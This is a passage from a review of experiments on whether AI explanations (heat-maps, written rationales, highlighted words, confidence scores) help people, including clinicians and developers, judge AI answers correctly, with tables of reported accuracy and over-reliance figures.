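For the grey pictures, people who saw explanations gave higher ratings on all five questions, and every difference was highly significant. Both groups saw the same wrong answers, so the systems' performance could not justify the higher ratings. People who saw explanations even rated the systems as better at recognising colours, which the systems could not do with these pictures. An informative explanation would have lowered that rating or left it unchanged. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the extra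 trust was unwarranted.

The explanations hid the fault because the systems could guess colours from the context. One system, asked what season a photograph showed, answered "fall" and cited green trees and dry grass, although its copy of the picture contained no green. Participants noticed that such explanations didn't fit the pictures. Their average ratings, depending on the system, were only 1.5 to 2.0 for the match between explanation and picture, but 3.3 to 3.5 for fluency. They still thought better of the systems than people who had seen no explanation did.

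A developer who relied on automatic scores would have missed the problem too. A standard measure of how closely an explanation resembles a reference text gave almost the same values for grey pictures (0.70 to 0.74) as for colour ones (0.71 to 0.76).

Explanations did not help users judge competence in Sieker and colleagues' experiment. Without explanations, people rated the systems 2.77 points more competent when they worked than when they were faulty, but with explanations the gap was only 2.25 points. When the answers were right, explanations lowered the average competence rating from 4.48 to 4.29. Most of the fall came from Park and colleagues' model, whose rating dropped from 4.50 to 3.71. Sieker and colleagues' conclusion that explanations make a system look more competent regardless of how it performs is therefore too broad.

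Explanations helped people slightly in spotting the system's weakness with colours, which is a benefit a developer would want. With grey pictures, people rated its ability with colours 0.26 points below the average of the other three abilities when they saw only answers, and 0.37 points below when they also saw explanations. But people also found the weakness without explanations, perhaps because almost all the questions about drawn scenes name a colour.

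The explanations did not mislead people about single answers. Participants with explanations marked 7 percent of the wrong answers and 92 percent of the right answers as correct, compared with 8 and 88 percent for participants without explanations. Both groups distinguished right answers from wrong ones well because they could check the answers by eye. The explanations therefore reassured participants about the system as a whole, which would do harm later, when a user asks the same system something they can't check.

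### Judging answers without the picture

In *Believing without Seeing*, participants read a question about a picture they can't see, along with a vision-language model's answer and written explanation, and decide whether the answer is right. Blind and low-vision users are in the same position. The experiment also tests two scores meant to show whether an explanation should be believed.

The first score, visual fidelity, measures whether the explanation describes the picture correctly. GPT-4o, a larger model, turns each visual detail in the explanation into a yes-or-no question and then answers these questions from the picture:

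visual fidelity = number of questions answered "yes" ÷ number of questions.

The second score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation rules out the other possible answers. The researchers hide any mention of the answers in the explanation. A separate language model then estimates, for each possible answer, the probability that the remaining text implies it:

contrastiveness = probability for the model's answer ÷ sum of the probabilities for all possible answers.

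In one example, a model asked what time of day a photograph shows answers "noon", citing a clock on a building and shadows that suggest a high sun. The model made up the shadows, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation never gives the time on the clock, so it fits "afternoon", the right answer, almost as well. The probabilities are 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning, which gives a contrastiveness of about 0.57. The product of the two scores is about 0.29, and this low value can warn users about the answer even though the explanation is fluent.

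In the main experiment, 30 people per condition each judged whether ten of LLaVA-1.5's answers were correct. The 100 questions came from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset that requires some general knowledge, and the model had answered 50 of them correctly. Participants could also say they were unsure. The accuracy column excludes "unsure" replies, while the other columns count them as neither accepting nor rejecting the answer. The share of right answers accepted is calculated from the published rates.

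| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | Accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 78.7% | 60.7% | 14.0% | 59.1% | 18 points |
| Explanation and random score | 69.3% | 50.7% | 18.0% | 59.9% | 19 points |
| Explanation and visual fidelity | 82.7% | 58.7% | 10.0% | 62.9% | 24 points |
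| Explanation and contrastiveness | 84.7% | 56.7% | 8.7% | 64.1% | 28 points |
| Explanation and product of both | 81.3% | 45.3% | 8.7% | 70.2% | 36 points |

With only the explanation, people believed three in five of the wrong answers. Showing the product of the two scores doubled discrimination between right and wrong answers, mostly because people accepted fewer wrong ones. The random score cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, but it also cut the acceptance of right answers by 9. Over-reliance alone is therefore a poor measure, because it can fall when people become more sceptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

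People did about equally well whether the product was labeled as a general confidence score or with the name of either component. Among four kinds of score with the same label, people made better decisions with those that better matched the model's actual success rate, though four is a small number for judging a trend.

Participants may have benefited mainly from a second opinion. GPT-4o answered 91 percent of a larger sample of these questions correctly, compared with 70 percent for LLaVA-1.5, so a user with access to GPT-4o would do better to ask it the question than to have it check an explanation. When smaller models did the checking, their scores still separated right from wrong answers to some extent, but the researchers didn't test those scores with users.

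LLaVA-1.5's own confidence might have helped users about as much as the product. On the larger sample, its confidence averaged 0.25 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 0.32 for the product, and it matched the model's actual accuracy more closely. On a harder set of university-level questions, its confidence barely distinguished right from wrong answers, with a gap of 0.06, compared with 0.09 for the product. No participants saw the model's own confidence, so its value to them remains untested.

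A smaller experiment in three steps shows what the explanation did before any score appeared. The same people judged each answer on its own, then with the explanation, and then with a quality score or a description in words. Pooling the seven groups who judged A-OKVQA questions gives these figures:

| | Answer only | With explanation | With explanation and score or description |
|---|---|---|---|
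| Unsure | 71% | 24% | 7% |
| Accuracy when not unsure | 59% | 61% | 63% |

For every 100 answers, people went from about 17 right and 12 wrong judgements to about 46 right and 30 wrong ones. The explanation led them to commit to a judgement far more often but barely changed the share they got right. Bonuses depended only on the last step, so participants had little reason to guess earlier, and some of their apparent doubt at the start may have been indifference.

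### Highlighted words and reasons written by experts

Explanations might fail because models produce bad ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared a model's explanations with a person's. The team included Fok, Weld and LIME co-developer Ribeiro.

The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two, people judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, while LIME highlighted the words that had counted most towards the system's answer, the text equivalent of a heat-map. The third task used 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test, with a written argument in place of highlights. The researchers selected examples on which the system was about as accurate as people (84 percent for the reviews and 65 percent for the logic questions), so that blind agreement could not produce the best result.

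All assisted groups saw the system's answer and confidence, and most also saw one of several kinds of explanation. For the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 89 percent when they saw the answer and confidence, and was 88 percent when they also saw highlighted words supporting the answer. People and the system together did better than either alone in all three tasks, but adding explanations never improved accuracy significantly over showing the confidence score.

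The totals were similar, but people's behaviour changed. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's answer raised people's accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong. Book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong about them, people did about 5 percent better with the highlights than with confidence alone. Most people could classify those reviews correctly without help, and they learned after each one whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed the obvious errors and came to rely on the system less.

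Better explanations didn't solve the problem. For the reviews, one of the researchers picked the most convincing phrase by hand. For the logic questions, the researchers adapted explanations from a preparation book or wrote their own. So when the system chose a wrong answer, people read a competent argument for it. A well-written explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive unless the writer knows the answer is wrong and can say so.

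The researchers also tried an adaptive display that explained only the system's answer when confidence was high, but gave reasons for the two most likely answers when confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the uncertain recommendations, as intended, but did not make significantly more correct decisions, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer themselves.

Participants still valued the explanations, so a company that surveyed its users would conclude that the explanations worked. Among participants who judged beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw the adaptive display with an expert's explanations called the system's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only confidence. The figures were 65 and 49 percent for book reviews and 63 and 45 percent for logic questions.

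### What a confidence score can do

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether people use confidence scores well. Seventy-two online workers used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, they first made their own prediction and then chose between it and the model's. Some saw the model's prediction when choosing, while others chose without seeing it. Half of the workers also saw how often the model was right about similar people.

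People who saw the model's confidence score chose its prediction much more often when confidence was above 80 percent than when it was low, while people who did not see the score chose it about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the score relied on the model appropriately in the sense that they accepted its predictions more often when the predictions were more likely to be right. Yet their final decisions were no more accurate than those of people who had not seen the score.

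Zhang and colleagues explain this by noting that the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants. On average, the participants did worse than the model at every level of confidence (65 percent correct overall, compared with 75 percent for the model). Another reason is that accepting the model's answer can be the better bet even when the model is often wrong. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60 percent of the time in similar cases, the other answer is right only 40 percent of the time. A user gains by rejecting the model's answer only if they have information about the case that the model lacks.

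The value of a confidence score depends on what the user can do after rejecting an answer. If users can leave a photograph unlabelled, or pass it to someone who knows trucks, the score can help them decide when to do so. Knowing that "pickup" is right 60 percent of the time is of little help to a user who has to choose between two labels.

In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of how strongly each fact had moved the model's prediction towards high or low income. The researchers had hoped that when the model's confidence was low, the bars would not clearly favour either prediction and people would be more cautious. The charts did not change how often people switched to the model's prediction or how accurate their answers were. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the confidence score visibly changed behaviour in a comparison group of the same size.

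### Whether explanations make people surer

Researchers disagree about whether explanations also raise people's confidence in their own decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people who first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw its explanation. The system's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8 percent, and their accuracy after the explanation was 48.8 percent. Their confidence rose over the three stages. The researchers had told them that the system was right about 76 percent of the time, so most participants would probably have done better to copy its answers.

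This experiment provides only weak evidence of reassurance. The published test statistics imply only about 27 participants, the increase in confidence was small, and the test covers all three stages together. People who answer the same question a third time may also feel surer because they have thought about it longer. The experiment does show that people who were more confident before they saw the system's answer were less likely to adopt a conflicting one, with the odds 42 percent lower for each additional point of confidence.

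*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared separate groups and found that people who saw an AI system's prediction were slightly more confident than people without any help, but adding an explanation made no measurable difference to confidence. Participants also tended to be right more often when they felt surer.

The two results are compatible if explanations reassure people mostly when they have little other information. The participants in *Believing without Seeing* couldn't see the picture, and an explanation moved many of them from doubt to a definite judgement. Someone who already has the facts of the case and the system's answer may have less doubt for an explanation to remove. None of these experiments tested this directly, and they used different tasks and scales.

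### The cost of checking

People may ignore the content of explanations because reading them critically isn't worth the trouble. Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of doing the task themselves against those of relying on the system. On this view, over-reliance is a choice that changes with the circumstances rather than a fixed defect of human thinking.

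Suppose, for example, that a system is right 90 percent of the time, a user loses one euro by accepting a wrong answer, and a check always finds the error. Accepting every answer costs the user 10 cents per answer on average, so it is sensible if the user values the effort of a check at 15 cents. Checking becomes worthwhile if an explanation reduces that effort to 4 cents, or if the loss rises to 2 euros. An explanation that is as hard to check as the original problem doesn't affect the choice.

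Vasconcelos and Jörke varied such costs and benefits in experiments where people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They report that explanations reduced over-reliance in some of these cases, contrary to the usual finding. In another experiment, they measured how much effort different explanations were worth to people. Their account fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, since an explanation that lets people verify an answer also makes checking easier.

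But people can fail to check even when checking looks easy. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the cases it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so participants could see that an ingredient on the plate was missing from the list.

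Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a warning when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, which Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing. These participants had to choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace. The figures for cases where the AI was right are not in the paper but are estimates based on its other figures.

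| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion found the right ingredient only 8 percent of the time, while about half of the people without help found it in the same meals. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64 to 48 percent. They also seem to have led to fewer correct decisions when the AI was right, which is why the totals are nearly equal. Discrimination rose from roughly 8 to 19 points.

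The designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show that making people decide first works better than making them wait. Because no group saw the suggestion without an explanation, we also don't know whether the explanation contributed to the 64 percent or whether people would have followed a bare suggestion just as often. We do know from the figures that people can overlook an error that a brief comparison with the photograph would expose.

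One reason for this, according to the cost-benefit account, is that only the best performer in each batch of participants earned a bonus, so hardly anyone gained from checking carefully. A clinician or an engineer has more to lose from a mistake, but may also have much less time for each picture.

People liked the most effective designs least. They found the system more complex with cognitive forcing, and those who trusted the AI more also followed its wrong suggestions more often. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, cognitive forcing improved accuracy when the AI was wrong from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy demanding thought. Among the others, accuracy went from 3 to 6 percent, a difference that could be chance.

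### Gains from agreeing with a better system

Many researchers have nevertheless reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues took eight earlier results of this kind and compared the accuracy of people alone, the system alone, and people using the system with explanations. In every case, the people using the system would have done better if they had accepted all of its answers. Four of the eight are shown here.

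| Task | People alone | System alone | People with system and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, first study | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, later study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrients in meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In every row of the table, people using the system did better than people alone. But when a system is so much better than its users, they can improve their decisions just by agreeing with it more often. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the first hotel-review study, by Lai and Tan, each addition to the display made people accept more of the system's answers, both right and wrong.

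## Experiments with clinicians

Experiments with clinicians are a stronger test of explanations than experiments with paid online workers. Clinicians know what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray and where to expect it, so they can compare a heat-map with their own knowledge. This meets Jacovi and colleagues' condition that users already have a belief about what good reasoning looks like. Clinicians can also fall back on their own diagnosis if they reject an output.

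Mistakes also matter more in medicine, since a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment. Experiments preserve only part of this advantage, because the clinicians in the studies below who judged stored pictures or written cases knew that no patient depended on their answers.

### A biased model with a map in the wrong place

Ray and colleagues' online workers saw maps that looked equally relevant for right and wrong answers. In a randomised study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan instead built faulty models whose heat-maps were plainly in the wrong place. This gave clinicians a visible reason to doubt the predictions.

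The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital physicians, reports that 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states took part. They read descriptions of nine patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians assessed three possible causes separately: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

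The clinicians had no help with the first two patients. They then saw AI predictions for six patients and the opinion of an imaginary colleague for the last. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see heat-maps with the predictions (226 people) or only the predictions (231 people). Some predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased ones.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account of the study, Malcom and Smith describe a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The explanation highlighted low bone density, which is common at that age but is not a sign of pneumonia. Real models can learn similar shortcuts. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says that if women are underdiagnosed with heart failure in a dataset, a model could learn from it that being female means a lower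 risk.

The table shows the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. The levels are sums of the published baseline and the published changes.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 73% |
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points | about 76% |
| Standard model, prediction and heat-map | +4.4 points | about 77% |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points | about 62% |
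| Biased model, prediction and heat-map | −9.1 points | about 64% |

The heat-maps did not protect clinicians from the biased models. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that adding them improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. If clinicians had ignored the biased predictions, their accuracy would have stayed near 73 percent. According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss without heat-maps was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

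Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps were meant to make it obvious that the model was "completely focused on areas of the chest X-rays unrelated to the clinical ...". The team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. Fok and Weld had conceded that a highlighted speck outside the lung might give a user reason to doubt a diagnosis of lung cancer. This experiment is strong evidence that clinicians often keep relying on a prediction even when the map gives them such an obvious reason to doubt it.

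The heat-maps also showed no sign of making clinicians more gullible. Accuracy with the biased models was slightly higher with the maps than without them, whereas it should have fallen further if the maps had only increased agreement with the models. The main outcome was accuracy, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the maps made clinicians more confident.

Clinicians may not have understood what a highlighted bone meant. Jabbour says they have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates, and the participants were people who make treatment decisions, not specialists in reading images. Some may also have blamed the heat-map method instead of the model. That would be reasonable, since Saporta and colleagues found that heat-maps locate disease on chest X-rays less well than radiologists do.

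### Explaining a diagnosis and locating a lesion

When a heat map highlights a bone to explain a pneumonia prediction, the clinician has to work out that the model is using the bone as a sign of age and that age is a poor reason for this diagnosis. An arrow pointing to a broken rib only has to show where the fracture is, so the clinician can look there and check whether the rib is broken.

A heat-map can be used to locate a finding or to explain a classification, depending on the question. When a doctor wants to know whether a lung lesion is present, a heat-map that highlights the lesion shows where it is, much as an arrow would. A doctor judging whether a visible mole is cancerous already knows where the mole is and needs to know which of its features matter.

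Suppose a system diagnoses melanoma and its heat map highlights an area that contains both a suspicious feature and a surgeon's skin marking. The dermatologist can't tell from the heat map which of them led to the diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) calls this missing information the interpretability gap.

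A mark showing where the system detected a lesion helps clinicians check only positive findings. If the system misses a lesion, there is no mark to examine.

### Arrows with advice that was always right

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested locating marks with 223 physicians in the United States and Canada. There were 106 radiologists and 117 internal or emergency medicine physicians, who often read chest X-rays but have much less training in it than radiologists.

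Gaube and colleagues asked each physician to review eight cases with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Four of the cases, chosen at random, also came with arrows pointing to the area of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. Half the physicians were told that the advice came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. In fact, a senior radiologist had prepared all the advice and arrows, and the advice was always right. The analysis left out two cases because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

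Arrows raised the accuracy of the internal medicine and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042). The radiologists' gain of 3.4 points was not significant (p = 0.12). Both groups were most accurate when the advice came with arrows and was labelled as coming from an AI, with 86.8 percent accuracy for the non-radiologists and 94.6 percent for the radiologists.

The arrows hardly affected confidence, changing the average by no more than about 0.1 points in either group on a scale from 1 to 7. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI system, but their accuracy did not rise significantly.

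These results can't show whether the arrows improved judgement. Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if the physician agreed with the advice, with or without a small modification. The advice was always right, so a physician who accepted all of it without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100 percent. The arrows reduced under-reliance, but the experiment couldn't measure over-reliance without any wrong advice. In an earlier experiment by the same team with the same cases, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice.

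### Boxes or similar cases

Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2024 experiment, led by Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood, that included wrong advice. It compared explanations that point to a region of the X-ray with explanations that show another case. Some physicians saw X-rays on which the AI, in co-author Paul Yi's words, "literally put a box around areas of pneumonia or other abnormalities". Others saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical X-ray of the diagnosis the AI suggested.

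Of the 220 participants, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight X-rays, first without advice and then with suggestions from a simulated AI system, six of which were right and two wrong. Radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation, so the experiment tested how physicians respond to good explanations, not whether a model can produce them.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
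|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes led to more correct diagnoses than comparison pictures did when the advice was right. One of the largest differences was for a rib fracture, a small finding that is easier to confirm once someone points to it. Among physicians who received correct advice, 64 percent diagnosed the fracture correctly with a box and 46 percent with a comparison picture.

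When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation. The 2.5-point difference between them was not significant, but with only two wrong suggestions per person, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Physicians agreed with the advice more quickly when shown boxes, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that some of them were relying on it without checking.

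The kind of explanation had no significant effect on physicians' confidence in their diagnosis or on how useful they found the advice. Radiologists rated correct advice as much more useful than incorrect advice, while the other physicians rated the two more similarly. Every participant saw an explanation, so we can't tell how either kind would compare with advice alone.

Physicians did poorly when the advice was wrong, which shows that they don't always check a mark even when they can. A box around a supposed pneumonia also draws attention to the wrong part of the image if the patient really has a collapsed lung. The physician must then reject the boxed finding and look elsewhere for the right one.

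### Heat-maps that helped radiologists find lesions

The clearest positive result with real heat-maps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Radiologists judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays contained at least one lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays did. All the radiologists saw an AI system's score, and about half also saw a heat-map. They made 5,650 judgements, which corresponds to 113 people judging 50 X-rays each.

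Balanced accuracy was 79.1 percent without heat-maps and 83.8 percent with them. This measure averages the share of pictures with lesions in which the lesion was found and the share of pictures without lesions that were correctly cleared. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from 1.1 to 8.3 percentage points, so the benefit could be small or substantial.

Both groups detected 90.4 percent of the pictures with lesions, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. The share of lesion-free pictures that radiologists cleared rose from about 68 to 77 percent. A heat-map could help reduce false alarms by showing radiologists which spot the system had flagged, or that it had not flagged a spot they were worried about.

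Greater agreement with the system might explain part of the gain, but it can't easily explain all of it. The published figures imply that the system missed two of the seven pictures with lesions and raised about three false alarms among the other 43. Radiologists who followed it blindly would have detected only 71.4 percent of the pictures with lesions, so many of them evidently overruled it when it missed one. But two misses provide little evidence of how well radiologists would catch others.

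Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a Siemens factory, where workers looked for defects in circuit boards. Heat-maps raised their balanced accuracy by 7.7 points. In this task too, a map that highlights a missing component shows the worker where to check.

### Dermatologists became surer but not more accurate

Chanda and colleagues tried to close the interpretability gap by building a system that names the features it detects as well as highlighting them. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 pictures of melanomas and harmless moles with features such as "grey patterns" or "white lines". The system learned to recognise these features and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two signs of it. It then displayed the names of those signs and used Grad-CAM to outline the relevant regions.

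In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed pictures in three phases: alone, with the system's diagnosis, and with both the diagnosis and the explanation. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2 percent alone, 72.3 percent with the diagnosis, and 73.2 percent with both. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant (p = 0.34).

The explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own decisions by 12 percent and their trust in the system's decisions by 18 percent, compared with the phase in which they saw only the diagnosis, but there was no measurable gain in accuracy.

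With explanations, clinicians also agreed with the system slightly more often, in 79.5 percent of cases instead of 77.1. When the system was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0 to 67.9 percent, but this second increase was not statistically significant (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9 points). The explanations may have increased over-reliance, but the experiment doesn't establish whether they did.

The clinicians also didn't trust the system more when it was more certain. During the explanation phase, they could see when the system was unsure, but their average trust was 6.96 for its uncertain predictions and 6.95 for its confident ones. Their trust was very weakly related to whether the system had named the same features as they had (a correlation of 0.087 when both gave the same diagnosis). If they had trusted the system because they had checked its reasons, we would expect a stronger relation.

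Other studies have also found higher trust among clinicians. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) looked at seven studies of medical imaging. Four linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In one survey of pathologists, 70 percent said highlighted image regions had increased their trust.

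### Tracking where dermatologists looked

A later experiment by the same group did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 pictures each while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9 percent with the system's diagnosis alone and 82.7 percent when they saw the same pictures again with explanations (p = 0.013).

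The gain of 2.8 points is less than half a picture per dermatologist. It was significant among the 51 people with a webcam but not among the 25 with the dedicated device. Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so a second look at the pictures may have helped too. A group that judged the pictures twice without explanations would have separated the two effects. The researchers argue that doctors don't remember medical images well, but their evidence comes from radiology.

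They suggest several reasons why this experiment found a gain and the earlier one didn't. The new system was more accurate (86.5 percent, up from 81). It displayed only the explanation it was most confident about, while the old one had also displayed doubtful ones. The dermatologists also had a single task and no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every picture. Because all of these changed at once, the comparison can't show which mattered.

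The eye tracking recorded fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the system than when they agreed (19.6 compared with 14.2 without explanations, and 22.7 compared with 16.7 with them). They evidently looked harder at disputed cases, but they did so even without explanations. When the system was wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference in fixations between the two rounds, so the data don't show that explanations prompted a closer look at the system's errors. The counts may have been higher in the second round because explanations put more on the screen to look at.

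### Why the results differ

Expertise, the most obvious explanation for the disagreements, did not have the same effect in every study. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of arrows was significant only for non-radiologists, although the radiologists' gain was not much smaller and they had less room to improve. In Prinster and Mahmood's experiment, boxes worked better than comparison pictures for non-radiologists only when the AI reported high confidence, and for radiologists only when it reported low confidence. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, clinicians with more experience of examining moles under magnification gained slightly more from explanations, while the 2025 experiment found no relation between this gain and years in dermatology.

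The kind of explanation may account for part of this. An arrow can show an inexperienced reader where to look. The name of a feature helps only readers who can tell whether the feature is there, and they are more likely to be specialists.

Two studies from 2026 support the distinction between locating and explaining. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about systems that work out how far a cancer has spread. The radiologists could use one type of explanation to check individual lesions and catch the system's local errors, but not to judge how the system had got from the lesions to the stage of the disease. Their confidence in the system rose when this explanation matched what they saw and fell when it exposed an error, which is how a useful explanation should affect confidence.

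*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with both a prediction and a heat-map. As in the 2024 melanoma experiment, almost all of the gain came from the prediction, and adding the heat-map did not improve accuracy significantly.

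Experiments without a prediction-only stage can't show how much explanations add to the predictions. For example, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) reports that 20 physicians were more accurate at predicting whether lung cancer treatment would control the disease when they had a model and its explanations (65 percent) than when they worked alone (57 percent). The explanations listed the influence of clinical factors and were not heat-maps. Without its prediction-only stage, the 2024 melanoma experiment would have reported a 7-point gain from "explainable AI", although the explanations contributed at most about one point.

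The share of wrong advice also affects the overall result. In Prinster and Mahmood's experiment, boxes led to 7.5 points more correct diagnoses than comparison pictures when the advice was right and 2.5 points fewer when it was wrong. If w is the share of wrong advice, the average advantage of boxes is

7.5 · (1 − w) − 2.5 · w = 7.5 − 10 · w.

Boxes would have an advantage of 7.5 points if none of the advice were wrong, as in Gaube and colleagues' experiment. The advantage would fall to 5 points if one suggestion in four were wrong, and to zero if three in four were wrong. This break-even point is uncertain because the loss with wrong advice is uncertain.

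Errors can also be concentrated in one group of patients, which the average share of wrong advice doesn't show. A model that predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80 could be right about most of a hospital's patients, but it would give a doctor on a ward for elderly people wrong advice far more often than the hospital's average suggests.

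## Experiments with developers searching for faults

Heat-maps could help a developer discover, before any doctor uses a model, that it predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80. The heat-maps would highlight bone in one elderly patient after another, and the developer could then compare the model's predictions for older and younger patients. Researchers test whether people notice such faults by building one into a model and counting how many people find it.

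### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

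Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning looked at ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were on photographs of a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

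| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations more than doubled the number of students who named the cue. Three students trusted the classifier but only two failed to name the cue, so at least one named it and still trusted the classifier.

The fault was unusually easy to find, because snow stands out and clearly isn't part of a wolf, and the ten photographs included both kinds of error that it causes. Almost half the students had named snow from the predictions alone. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the gain may come from the second look. The students also judged only a bad classifier, so the fall in trust doesn't show that they could tell a bad classifier from a good one.

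### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues tested that ability with their newsgroup classifier, which relied on words such as "Posting". They made a second version by removing many such words from the training data, and tested both on web pages about Christianity and atheism. The original got 57.3 percent right and the cleaned version 69.0 percent. On the newsgroup test messages, the original got 94.0 percent right and the cleaned version 88.6 percent, so a developer who chose by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

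Online workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations from the two classifiers, with six messages and six words per message. They were good at picking the version that did better on the web pages, and did better still when a program chose which messages they saw. The program first gives each word an importance, based on its weights in all the explanations:

importance of word j = √(Σ |weight of j in explanation i|), with the sum over all explanations i.

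It then adds one explanation at a time, always the one whose new words have the highest total importance. Suppose "Posting" has an importance of 3, "God" 2 and "Host" 1. An explanation with "Posting" and "God" comes first, with a total of 5. One with "Posting" and "Host" would then add 1, and one with only "God" would add nothing. A developer with time for six explanations therefore sees more of the words the model relies on than in six random ones.

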